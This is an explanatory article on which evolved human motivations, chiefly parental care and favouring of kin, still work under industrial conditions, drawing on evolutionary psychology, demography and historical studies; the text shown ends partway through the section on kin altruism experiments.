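# Evolved human motivations that stayed robust through industrial modernity

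## What it means for an evolved drive to survive a changed environment

Evolved motivations are the lasting wants and aversions that natural selection built into human beings, such as care for children, loyalty to kin, the pursuit of status and a sense of fairness. Selection shaped them mostly while people lived in small foraging groups. Industrial society is about two and a half centuries old in Britain and much younger in most of the world, which is too short a time for selection to rebuild a complex motivation. People therefore live among wages, cities and supermarkets with motivations that evolved before any of these existed. Some of these motivations still lead to roughly the results they used to and others plainly do not, but researchers in evolutionary psychology, anthropology and demography disagree about how to tell the two apart.

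A drive is a lasting motivation that makes a person seek or avoid something for its own sake. Hunger is a drive, and so is a parent's urge to comfort a crying baby. The perceived feature that triggers a drive is its cue. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) treats psychological adaptations as if–then rules that take a cue as input. Its example is the liking for sweetness: if food tastes sweet, eat it now. This rule refers only to taste, not to calories or offspring, but it was a good rule where food was scarce and sweetness usually meant ripe fruit.

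### Drives without a goal of spreading genes

Suppose that ancestral parents differed, partly for genetic reasons, in how strongly a baby's cry moved them. The more responsive parents kept more of their babies alive, the babies inherited the disposition, and after enough generations nearly everyone had it. Nobody needed to want more descendants for this to happen. People inherited a disposition to respond to crying, and they work out for themselves how to act on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* makes the same point about food, noting that evolution instilled hunger, not the behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

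The quantity that selection tends to increase is inclusive fitness, the success of an individual's genes through the individual's own offspring and through help given to relatives who share those genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, restate it in a compact form. Take an individual whose behaviour departs from the population average by an amount Δz. Its inclusive fitness is

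w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

where w̄ is average reproductive success, β₀ is the effect of the behaviour on the individual's own reproduction (per unit of departure), β₁ is the effect on the reproduction of a social partner, and r is their relatedness: one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings, one eighth for cousins. A woman whose unusual helpfulness lets her sister raise two extra children gets credit for one child, less whatever the help cost her in children of her own. The sister gets no credit for those two, since otherwise the same children would count twice. (Selection favours the help when the bracket is positive, a condition that biologists call Hamilton's rule.)

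Biologists still argue about this accounting. Fromhage and colleagues think it discards social effects that matter and cannot explain extreme altruism such as that of sterile termite workers. They would replace it with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits that an individual receives from others. In a rebuttal, Wild and West argue that Hamilton's definition removes only the effects peculiar to one individual's neighbours and keeps the population average. Birch (2017) describes a limit that is harder to resolve in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. The sum makes sense for an individual only if the effects of different helpers add together and each effect depends on its helper alone. He thinks real populations rarely meet those conditions exactly, but come close when selection is weak. These disputes probably matter very little for human drives, because the human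 evidence mostly consists of counts of children and grandchildren, which are far too coarse to show the disputed corrections.

Whether people aim at inclusive fitness matters much more. The anthropologist Donald Symons argued that they do not. His *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) separated two claims that his colleagues often conflated. A trait is an adaptation if selection built it because of some effect it had in the past, and it is adaptive if it helps its bearer reproduce now. The taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive today.

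Symons was writing against researchers who counted people's offspring to show that behaviour maximizes fitness. One of them, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that all the variety in human social life might follow from a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. Symons replied that no mind could run on such a rule, any more than a chess program could consist of the one instruction to win. A chess player needs ways of spotting threats and judging exchanges, and a person needs particular responses to particular situations. Symons also argued that most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families, yet few follow the example. His opponent Paul Turke held that conscious planning evolved to cope with new social conditions, and so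 might approximate a general fitness maximizer. If it does, it is strange that people pass up such an obvious way of having more descendants.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, explained the phrase using a taste bud that detects sugar. It evolved because a long line of ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and reproduced. All that exists inside a person today is the resulting structure, a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, which may lead to overeating when the person is surrounded by cheap chocolate.

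A father who sits up all night with a sick child wants the child to get better, with no hidden calculation about genes. Selection explains why human fathers tend to want such things, which is a separate question from what this father is trying to do. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, attribute much confusion to mixing these levels of explanation and so treating evolution's metaphorical "goal" as the organism's own.

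### The ancestral environment and what industrial life changed

Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation's ancestral environment as a "statistical composite" of the conditions that affected it while selection was shaping it, each weighted by how often it occurred and how much it mattered for fitness. The eye and the faculty of language therefore have different ancestral environments. For most human drives, the composite covers a range of conditions, mainly those of small foraging groups, but the relevant features differ from drive to drive. Symons points out that calling an environment novel means only that at least one feature to which the species is adapted now lies outside that feature's historical range. Other features can stay the same, as gravity has, or change little, as conditions in the womb have.

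A single change in the environment can stop an evolved mechanism from serving its original function. In Israeli kibbutzim, which were communal settlements, unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from their earliest years and later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by the Westermarck mechanism, through which close contact in early childhood dampens later attraction. Among foragers, children who grew up that closely were often relatives, so early contact was a reliable cue of kinship and the mechanism reduced inbreeding. Kibbutz children had the same early contact but were unrelated, so the mechanism worked as it always had but steered them away from suitable partners.

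Industrial life changed many parts of the human environment at about the same time. Child mortality collapsed. Contraception allowed people to have sex without having children. Wage work moved production out of the household. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that, as a result, children stopped contributing to their own keep, jobs came to require years of schooling, and the relatives who used to help with childcare scattered. Food became cheap and plentiful while daily work demanded less movement. More people lived in cities, among strangers whose reputations they did not know, and states took over much of the protection, punishment and insurance that kin and neighbours had provided. Through mass media, people spent much of their time seeing and hearing about others they would never meet. Families also shrank. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding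 Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, demographers describe a first transition from typically more than five children per mother to fewer than three, which most European countries went through between the later nineteenth century and about 1970.

Mismatch occurs when a drive still operates but a changed environment makes its results worse, either for the person or for fitness. A result can be bad for fitness and still be quite agreeable for the person. Environmental change does not always produce mismatch. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, given how much the population has grown.

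### Three questions to ask of a drive

A drive could have "survived" industrial modernity in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different ones. Drive strength is how much effort, time or money people still give to the drive. Target success is how far acting on the drive still achieves its target, which is the outcome the drive moves people to bring about, as defined by its ancestral role. Fitness effect is how much acting on the drive still adds to inclusive fitness.

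Consider a couple in a large city who have one daughter. They rent a flat they can barely afford because it is near a good school, they pay for a tutor and a dentist, and both have turned down better jobs to be home in the evenings. Their drive to care for a child is strong by any measure. (Some of the school fees may be buying status too, which is a standing problem with using money to measure a single drive.)

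The target of parental care is a child who survives and thrives, and the daughter does both, so target success is also high. This is partly because of clean water and vaccines, but parental care still contributes, since a child whom nobody looks after still fares badly.

The tutor adds almost nothing to the couple's fitness, or expected number of descendants, because the daughter would almost certainly have reached adulthood on half the spending. The money and years they spent on her could have gone to raising a brother or sister. If the neighbours raise three children who have two children each, they will have six grandchildren, and the daughter would need to have six children to give her parents as many.

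"Low" here means low compared with what the couple could have done, and counting births is not enough to make that comparison. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a mother had and how those children fared. A small family could in principle leave more descendants in the long run if its children did well enough. There is reason to doubt this under modern conditions. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025) cites research suggesting that having more children and spending less on each may still leave more descendants who go on to reproduce.

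The couple therefore score high on the first two questions and low on the third. Someone who looks only at the first two answers will conclude that parental care survived industrialization very well, while someone who looks only at the third will conclude that it failed, even if they agree on every fact of the couple's life.

### Why the target comes first

Target success depends on how the target is defined, and a careless definition settles the answer in advance. If a researcher sees that modern parents pay for schooling and concludes that schooling is the target of parental care, then parental care succeeds wherever parents pay for school, and nothing could have counted as failure. If the target is instead defined as spreading genes, every drive fails wherever it no longer adds to fitness, and target success becomes the same measure as fitness effect.

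Another weakness of working backwards from present behaviour is that, with enough extra assumptions, almost any behaviour can seem to serve a purpose. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with the kibbutz. A researcher determined to find a benefit in not marrying one's childhood companions could propose that strangers are easier to deceive and therefore make more manageable spouses. If that idea failed, the researcher could propose another.

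The remedy is to define the target before looking at what the drive does today. This means stating the problem that ancestral people repeatedly faced, the cue that accompanied it, and the result that made responding to the cue useful. For the Westermarck mechanism, the target is avoiding sex with close kin. Sexual aversion between unrelated people raised together on a kibbutz therefore counts as a misfire, even if they turned out to have had more children.

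Present-day reproductive success cannot show what a trait evolved to do. Symons gives the example of fever. The animals with the highest fevers may well leave the fewest offspring, because they were the sickest to begin with, but fever's function would still be to fight infection.

Applying this rule still requires judgement, because nobody can observe the ancestral past directly. Critics charge that evolutionary explanations choose their targets after the fact. Tooby and Cosmides answer that the difficulty of studying the past does not justify studying the present instead, and that the design of living organisms is evidence about past conditions. That seems right, though some targets are much better supported than others. No one seriously doubts that ancestral parents had to keep infants alive, but it is much harder to say what a sense of fairness was for.

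Proponents of the drift claim argue that every evolved drive stops reliably producing the effects selection favoured it for once growing capabilities transform the environment.

### What counts as evidence

Comparing societies can show whether a drive appears among foragers, farmers and wage earners, and how much people in each setting will give up for it. Studying historical change can also show the order of events, such as whether spending on each child rose before or after families shrank. Both methods are limited because societies and centuries differ in many ways at once. Experiments can vary a single cue or price and measure how people respond, but the stakes are small and the settings artificial. These methods provide little evidence about how a drive affects fitness, which requires records of how many descendants each person had.

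The data behind *When fecundity does not equal fitness* come from parish registers that Finnish clergymen were legally required to keep. Researchers can use these registers to count each woman's children and grandchildren and to compare families by the husband's occupation. Industrial populations were studied less for a long time. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that behavioural ecologists had partly dismissed them, assuming that people with so few children were unlikely to be maximizing fitness. Researchers have begun to fill this gap with larger databases, some of which now span several generations.

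Today's foragers differ from our ancestors because they have histories as long as anyone else's, trade with farmers and deal with governments. *Beyond Comorbidity* (2026) reasonably calls studies of them valuable but imperfect evidence about ancestral conditions. Drawing on fieldwork from the 1980s, Symons discusses the Efe, who hunted and gathered in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco and cannabis, with devastating effects on their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day to get a supply that lasted twelve hours.

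## Care for one's own children

Hardly anyone disputes that the target of parental care is a child who survives and grows up able to cope. *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) cites an estimate that about a quarter of infants died before their first birthday at points between 500 BC and AD 1950. The survivors needed feeding for a long time. *Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues) reports that chimpanzees can produce as much food as they eat from about the age of five, whereas human children take until somewhere between fifteen and twenty-two. A parent who lost interest at weaning would have left few descendants. Adults therefore have to be drawn to a newborn and then stay interested for two decades, and a single mechanism is unlikely to produce both effects.

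### Infant faces and crying

In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz listed the features he thought trigger parental behaviour in people: a large head with a domed forehead, large eyes set low in the face, chubby cheeks, short thick limbs and soft, elastic skin. He called this set the baby schema, based it on observation without taking measurements, and later added clumsy movement.

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, tested the facial part of the baby schema experimentally. They altered photographs of seventeen babies, changing the width of the face, the height of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth to make a more infantile and a less infantile version of each. They kept the changes within normal proportions so that every picture still looked like a real child. Some undergraduates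 rated how cute the babies were, and others rated how much they would like to take care of them. Both ratings rose with the infantile features. Men and women agreed about cuteness, but only the women reported a stronger wish to care for the more infantile versions than for the unaltered ones.

The caretaking result comes from 44 people, with an average age of about nineteen, who looked at each picture for four seconds. Wanting to look after a baby in a photograph is also very different from getting up at night to care for a real one.

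Evidence from the brain is mixed. Glocker (2009) found that more infantile faces activated the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Kawaguchi and Waller note that the participants were young women without children, and that another research group found no such difference in mothers. They add that no one seems to have tested whether facial features affect how other animals treat their young, so the response may be peculiar to humans. Humans do extend this response to other animals. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, showed altered faces of babies, dogs and cats to children aged three to six, who looked longer at the more infantile version whatever the species.

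An infant's looks can also reduce care. According to studies that Kawaguchi and Waller review, mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive babies tended to keep to routine care. Adults can also be less drawn to faces with signs of low body weight, illness or premature birth. This makes evolutionary sense because a baby gains from getting as much care as it can, but its parents may have other children to provide for, now or later. A baby's appearance could therefore influence how much parents invest as well as whether they respond.

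Babies' crying works at a distance and in the dark. It also seems to vary less between cultures than differences in infant care would suggest. In *Crying in !Kung San Infants*, Barr, Konner and colleagues (1991) studied a foraging people of southern Africa who carry their babies almost constantly and respond to them very quickly. The babies cried about as often as Western babies, with a similar peak in the first months, but each bout was much shorter. The bouts appear to be shorter because adults respond sooner.

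### Hormones and contact

In mammals, the hormone oxytocin contributes to labour and milk release, and in rats and sheep it also helps start maternal behaviour. The evidence for women is mostly correlational, because researchers cannot block a new mother's hormones to see whether she loses interest in her baby, as they can with animals. Prairie voles are one of the few mammals whose males look after their young. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes experiments in which blocking the receptors for either oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin alone did not significantly reduce vole fathers' huddling and licking, but blocking both together did.

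Men's hormones also change when they become fathers. In *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males*, Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2011) followed 624 young men in and around Cebu City in the Philippines, measuring their testosterone in 2005 and again about five years later. Among men who found a partner and became fathers in between, median testosterone fell by 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening, much more than among men who stayed single and childless.

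Earlier studies had compared fathers with other men at a single point in time, so they could not rule out that men with low testosterone were simply more likely to become fathers. But in Cebu, the men who later became fathers had started with higher levels. *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone*, the researchers' article in Scientific American, adds that fathers of newborns had the largest evening drop, a median of 49%, and that levels seemed to recover partly after about a month. Men who spent three or more hours a day with their children had lower levels than fathers who reported no childcare, although men's levels before fatherhood had not predicted how much care they would give. In Tanzania, fathers had lower testosterone than other men in a group that expects fathers to look after children, but not in a group without that expectation.

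This looks like a mechanism that responds to being an active father, and the Cebu men lived in and around a modern city of almost three million people. The hormone's effect on behaviour is less clear. The meta-analyses cited in *A holistic review of fatherhood* found a small to medium fatherhood effect. In *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior*, fathers with less testosterone in their hair responded more sensitively to their infants, but this result was exploratory, and studies of the question have had conflicting results.

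Physical contact with children is the obvious possible cause of fathers' lower testosterone. Gettler, McKenna and colleagues (2012), in *Does Cosleeping Contribute to Lower Testosterone Levels in Fathers?*, found lower evening testosterone in Cebu fathers who slept on the same surface as their children. But when the Cebu team measured 42 fathers before they played with their children and up to an hour afterwards, the fathers' testosterone did not change. The experiment in *Effects of a Baby Carrier Intervention on Fathers' Sensitivity* randomly assigned fathers to use a baby carrier or a baby seat. It found that the carrier had no lasting effect on the fathers' sensitivity, involvement or hormones, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

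In the 1970s the paediatricians Marshall Klaus and John Kennell argued that mothers bond with their babies during a sensitive period just after birth. Something like this happens in sheep, where a ewe learns to recognize her own lamb within hours and rejects others. Later studies of women gave the idea little support. Human attachment seems to build up over weeks and months of looking after a particular child, so it can also develop in people who were not present at the birth.

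Once the bond exists, infantile features matter much less. Parents still care about a twelve-year-old who has lost her domed forehead and chubby cheeks, and they plan for her. Because they want that particular child to do well, they can notice when she is ill or unhappy and try another remedy if the first one fails. Parents can therefore learn to use vaccines and schools, which no ancestral cue pointed to. A taste for sweetness does not adjust in a comparable way when the diet becomes harmful.

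### What people say matters to them

Psychologists have compared parental care with other motives using the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire that measures eleven motives with six statements each. People rate how much they agree with each statement from 1 to 7. Someone who scores high on care for children agrees, for instance, that providing for their children is important.

Ko and colleagues surveyed 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, people rated caring for family above looking for a mate. The gap was 1.62 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. For caring for one's own children, the gap was 1.67. The first figure was 1.54 before Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021) fixed coding errors in the Spanish data in *Corrigendum*. Women scored higher than men on both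 kinds of care, but those differences were small by comparison, at 0.32 and 0.18.

People mostly stop looking for a mate once they have found one, which makes it easy for family to rank higher. Single people provide a fairer comparison. Among them the gap between family and mate-seeking was still 1.03, and in a sample of American undergraduates it was 1.52. Neither figure is about parenthood, because the family scale covers parents, siblings and other relatives, and only people with children were supposed to answer the questions about children.

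*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) extended the survey to 15,915 people in 42 countries. The first wave ran from 2016 to 2019 and the second during the pandemic in 2020. In the first wave, keeping a partner (5.69) and caring for family (5.66) had the highest averages. Among the broad motives, belonging to a group came next (4.98), followed by status (4.60), self-protection (4.59), avoiding disease (4.02) and, lastly, finding a mate (3.41). Averages for a few of the countries surveyed in both waves show how much these ratings vary.

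| Country | Finding a mate, 2016–19 | Status, 2016–19 | Care for family, 2016–19 | Care for children, 2016–19 | Care for children, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.20 | 4.27 | 5.33 | 6.00 | 6.05 |
| Canada | 3.77 | 4.40 | 5.62 | 4.07 | 5.89 |
| China | 3.79 | 5.08 | 5.90 | 5.15 | 6.18 |
| Senegal | 3.37 | 5.81 | 6.39 | 5.22 | 5.30 |
| Spain | 3.21 | 3.76 | 6.15 | 6.55 | 5.35 |
| United Kingdom | 3.34 | 4.29 | 5.66 | 5.06 | 6.36 |
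| United States | 3.27 | 4.37 | 5.21 | 5.41 | 5.83 |
| All countries in the wave | 3.41 | 4.60 | 5.66 | 5.37 | 5.76 |

The family ratings are consistently high. In 2020 the lowest country average for family care (Sweden, at 4.84) was above the highest for seeking a mate (Israel, at 4.17). The ratings for children are much less steady. Between the two waves they rose sharply in Canada and fell sharply in Spain, probably because the samples contained few parents, and different ones each time. In several countries ten people or fewer answered the questions about children. One such sample, from Singapore, had an implausible average of 1.00, the lowest possible rating, with no variation.

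The participants were young, with average ages of 24 and 29, and many came from universities or online panels. They also reported their own motives, and few people would willingly deny that providing for their children is important. Ko and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that the same ordering appeared when people ranked goals instead of rating them. They concede that they cannot rule out biased answers and that behavioural measures would help.

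The surveys also lack a pre-industrial baseline, since students in Dakar do not represent eighteenth-century farmers, let alone foragers. The results support the claim that people in countries at very different levels of wealth say care for family is among their strongest motives. They cannot show whether parental care grew, shrank or stayed the same as those countries industrialized.

### Time spent with children

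Time diaries avoid some of these problems because people account for a whole day instead of rating their devotion. *Educational Gradients in Parents' Child-Care Time Across Countries, 1965–2012* (Dotti Sani and Treas, 2016) uses diaries from about 122,000 parents in eleven Western countries. It estimates that the average mother's childcare rose from 54 minutes a day in 1965 to 104 in 2012, and the average father's from 16 minutes to 59. Mothers' time fell only in France. By the end of the period, university-educated parents were spending more time on their children than other parents, even though they typically lose more pay for each hour away from work.

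Some of this increase may come from a change in what people record. A mother who did laundry in 1965 while her children played in the yard probably recorded laundry, while one who sits on the floor doing a puzzle with her toddler records childcare. But people do not usually reclassify their time this way unless they think playing with a child is worth doing, and fathers' recorded childcare time more than tripled.

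Garey and Valerie Ramey argued in *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) that as more applicants competed for places at selective universities, parents felt they had to spend more hours preparing their children. In the American data they used, childcare time rose sharply only from the mid-1990s, and most of all among graduates. As further evidence they cited Canada, where competition for university places is less intense and graduate parents had not increased their time in the same way. Doepke and Zilibotti argue more broadly in *Love, Money, and Parenting* (2019) that parents push their children harder where incomes are more unequal and education pays more.

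Competition probably explains much of the American pattern. It is a weaker explanation for the whole rise in parents' time with children since the 1960s, which Dotti Sani and Treas also found in Scandinavia, where incomes are much more equal. Smaller families, less housework and new ideas about child development may also have contributed. Even if competition for university places explained the entire rise, parents would still be competing on behalf of their children. But competition makes hours a less reliable measure of how strong the drive to care is, because parents whose feelings haven't changed could double their hours when the consequences of falling behind get worse.

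### Neglect and abandonment

Parents' behavior in parts of early modern Europe is hard to reconcile with a strong motivation to care for one's own children. In 1780 the head of the Paris police estimated that mothers themselves nursed only about 1,000 of the roughly 21,000 babies born in the city each year. Most of the others went to wet nurses in the countryside, where many died. In London, Parliament paid the Foundling Hospital between 1756 and 1760 to accept every infant brought to it. Nearly 15,000 arrived, and about two thirds of them died. Some mothers left a token or a scrap of cloth to identify the child later, but parents reclaimed fewer than one in a hundred of the children admitted in the hospital's first two decades. Parents in many societies, including foraging ones, have also killed newborns.

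In *Centuries of Childhood*, published in French in 1960, the French historian Philippe Ariès used evidence from art, dress and schooling to argue that medieval society had no idea of childhood as a distinct stage of life, and that parents could not let themselves grow too attached to children who would probably die. On this view, the devoted parent is largely a modern invention, so the drive to care for one's children would have originated in industrial society instead of surviving it.

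For *Forgotten Children* (1983), Linda Pollock read nearly 500 British and American diaries and autobiographies from 1500 to 1900. The writers worried when their children were ill, enjoyed their first words, and grieved when they died. She found little change over the four centuries. The diarists were literate and mostly comfortable, so her sources reveal little about the women who went to the Foundling Hospital. But high mortality affected the diarists' children too, so the diaries and autobiographies are enough to refute the claim that parents in general were indifferent.

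In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy offers a way to accept both bodies of evidence. She argues that a human mother's commitment to a newborn was never automatic. Ancestral mothers needed help to raise a child, and a woman who tried with no food, partner or nearby relatives might lose both the new baby and an older child. Selection would then have favoured mothers whose attachment depended partly on their circumstances around the time of birth.

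The idea that a mother's care depends on her circumstances makes testable predictions. Without them it could explain anything, since devoted mothers would confirm it and so would mothers who abandon their babies, as long as someone could point to a hardship. One prediction is that abandonment should increase when times are hard, and in eighteenth-century France it tended to rise with the price of bread. Another is that the same woman should behave differently as her situation improves. *Ayoreo Infanticide* (Bugos and McCarthy, 1984) reported this among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, where women often killed babies born during unstable early relationships and became affectionate mothers to children born later. The aversion to infants who look ill or premature also fits the idea, since such babies had poor prospects.

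Hrdy's account of parental care as a conditional drive seems to me the best available reading of the record, though it complicates the idea that the drive "survived" industrialization. Industrial societies have given most parents a reliable food supply, fewer pregnancies and a strong expectation that each child will live. Such a drive should operate at close to full strength in these circumstances. Modern parents may therefore be more consistently devoted than their ancestors without any change in the underlying motivation.

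### Genes or the bond

Parents usually share genes with the children they raise, so it is hard to tell from ordinary families whether genetic relatedness or the parent-child bond sustains care. Studying step-parents and adoptive parents can help separate the two, because they raise children who are not genetically theirs.

The Canadian psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson studied killings of children by parents and step-parents because official records captured these more reliably than lesser harms. They calculated from Canadian data that stepfathers beat small children to death at more than a hundred times the rate of genetic fathers. Such killings are rare even in stepfamilies, at a few hundred per million children a year. Daly and Wilson argued that parental love normally restrains people exasperated by a child, and that step-parents on average feel less of it. They did not claim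 that selection had favoured killing stepchildren.

Temrin, Buchmayer and Enquist (2000), in *Step-parents and Infanticide*, found no such excess in Swedish homicides from 1975 to 1995. Daly and Wilson objected that the Swedish analysis had pooled children of all ages, although parents mostly kill very young children and stepchildren tend to be older. When Daly and Wilson compared children of the same age, the excess reappeared. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2019), in *Child Homicides by Stepfathers*, reexamined the British figures and estimated the risk to young stepchildren at about sixteen times that to genetic children. For live-in stepfathers, the estimate fell to about six times after they allowed for the men's age, since stepfathers of small children are often young and young men are more violent. They found no extra risk for stepchildren above the age of four. The difference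 looks real but much smaller than the original figure, and other troubles in these households may explain part of what remains.

Evidence from adoption suggests that parents do not always invest more in genetic children. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (Hamilton, Cheng and Powell, 2007) used a survey of about 13,000 American families with a child in the first year of school, 161 of them headed by two adoptive parents. It compared what parents provided, including books, computers, help with homework and time spent talking. Adoptive couples provided more than couples raising their genetic children. Much of the difference arose because adoptive couples were older, richer and better educated, but they still provided at least as much after the researchers adjusted for this.

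Adoptive parents wanted a child badly enough to go through a long application, and agencies turned away people who seemed unsuitable. Because of this selection, the study cannot show that an average adult would care equally for any child, but it does show that parents can give a very high level of care to a child who is not genetically related to them. This is a problem for the view that parents pursue their genetic interests directly.

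Adoptive parents' care is much easier to explain if parental care responds to cues that normally indicate relatedness. For most of human history, the baby whom a woman nursed and carried for months was nearly always her own, so there was little selection for a further test of relatedness. An adopted infant provides the same contact, much as unrelated playmates on a kibbutz provided the early contact that normally indicates a sibling. A stepfather usually meets the child later, and often because he wants to live with the mother. The contrast between adoptive parents and step-parents is what one would expect if care depends heavily on early contact and on having wanted the child, though genetic relatedness may still make some difference.

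Care from a family also affects how well children develop. In Romania, Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues randomly assigned 136 young children from orphanages to foster families or continued institutional care, and reported the results in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007). The orphanages fed and housed the children but gave them little individual attention. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, against 73 for those who had stayed, and those who moved to a family at a younger age tended to gain more.

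## Favouring relatives in modern economies and states

Among foragers, parents seldom raised children alone, and adults needed help too. A forager who broke a leg could not hunt for weeks and relied on brothers, sisters and other kin for much of their food. Loyalty to kin evolved because it helped relatives survive such times and go on to raise children. Today people also help their relatives through family businesses, job referrals and bequests.

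### When selection favours helping a relative

A gene that made people give food away would normally become rarer, because its carriers would raise fewer children than people who kept their food. Hamilton pointed out that a relative may carry a copy of the same gene, inherited from a shared ancestor. Help can then spread the gene if the relative gains enough from it. His rule is that selection favours helping when

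rB > C

Here r is again relatedness, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and C is the number the helper gives up. (This is the condition for a positive bracket in the formula for inclusive fitness, with B in place of β₁ and −C in place of β₀.)

Suppose a woman gives away food in a bad season, which lowers the number of children she can expect to raise by 0.2 and raises a hungry recipient's expected number by 0.6. If the recipient is her full sister, r is one half and rB is 0.3, more than the 0.2 the giver loses, so selection favours the gift. If the recipient is a first cousin, r is one eighth and rB is only 0.075, so selection works against it. Selection would favour the gift only if a sister gained more than 0.4 children, or a cousin more than 1.6.

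The rule depends on B as well as relatedness, so it does not imply that people should help relatives in proportion to relatedness, although many tests assume that it does. A cousin who would otherwise starve can have a stronger claim than a sister who has eaten, because B is much larger for the cousin. An elderly uncle who will have no more children has a weak claim. Kinship may also matter less than exchange. On a reservation of the Ache, former foragers in Paraguay, households give food mainly to those who produce little or have given them food, whether or not they are kin.

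### How people recognise relatives

People can't see genes, so a disposition to favour relatives has to rely on cues of relatedness. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that the mind keeps a running estimate, or "kinship index", of how closely related each familiar person is. In their model, the index affects both how willing people are to help someone and how averse they are to sex with that person.

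In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) argue that people cannot simply learn which cues indicate kinship, because they would already need to know who their relatives were to check the cues. Being told is not a good solution either. They give the example of a mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another. She is equally related to all three and gains if they treat one another alike. But each son is twice as closely related to his brother as to his half-sister, so selection would favour a distinction that the mother has no reason to teach.

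Older children can best identify a sibling by seeing their own mother look after a newborn, because she is almost certainly the baby's mother too. Younger children cannot have seen this with their older siblings, so Lieberman and colleagues predicted that they would rely instead on how many years they had lived in the same home while growing up.

Their surveys of more than 600 people fitted this prediction. Younger siblings reported helping an older sibling more if they had lived together longer. Among older siblings, having seen their mother care for the baby correlated with helping at 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That correlation fell only to 0.22 after the researchers allowed for years of shared residence, whereas the correlation between shared residence and helping fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after they allowed for maternal care. Shared residence even predicted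 help towards siblings whom people knew to be adopted or step-siblings.

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in helping, and all the answers were self-reported. The main pattern seems to replicate, since Sznycer and colleagues found support for both cues in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Seeing one's father care for the newborn made no difference, even though it could have helped children tell full siblings from half-siblings.

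The cues fail when unrelated children grow up like siblings. The usual example is the kibbutz, for which writers usually cite Joseph Shepher's 1971 study. He found no marriages within a peer group among 2,769 marriages of people from the second generation, according to the abstract reproduced by PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. Taiwanese families once adopted infant girls to marry their sons, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who grew up apart.

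But marriage records measure attraction only indirectly. When sociologists later interviewed people from kibbutz peer groups, many remembered being attracted to their peers and very few remembered aversion. They also recalled that adults often disapproved of such romances. The evidence on helping is more relevant to kin loyalty, and there the cue appears to misfire as predicted, since people from kibbutzim report helping a peer more if they lived together longer. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families that combine children from different relationships, likewise found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

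Industrial life has left these two cues largely intact. Most children with a younger sibling still see their mother care for the baby, and siblings still usually share a home for years. Cousins and aunts are more likely to live far away than they were in a foraging camp, so industrial life has probably weakened the cues for these relatives more than those for siblings.

### Paying a cost for relatives

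People can easily claim in a questionnaire that they would make sacrifices for a brother, so Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tested this by making help painful. Participants sat against a wall with their thighs horizontal and no seat beneath them. The position grows more painful over time, steeply so after about 100 seconds. Before each trial, the researchers named one beneficiary, who received more money the longer the participant held the position.

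Twenty-four Oxford students did this on successive days for themselves and for relatives of different degrees, at 40 pence for every 20 seconds. The relatives were all of reproductive age and lived elsewhere. Students held the position longest for themselves, then for a parent or sibling, then for a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew. They made no less effort for cousins than for that last group, and the men made more.

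A second experiment with forty London students added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients, and participants again made more effort for close relatives than for unrelated recipients. Madsen and colleagues then ran the experiment with Zulu participants in South Africa. They report that people in both cultures endured more for closer relatives, although effort did not fall linearly as relatedness decreased.

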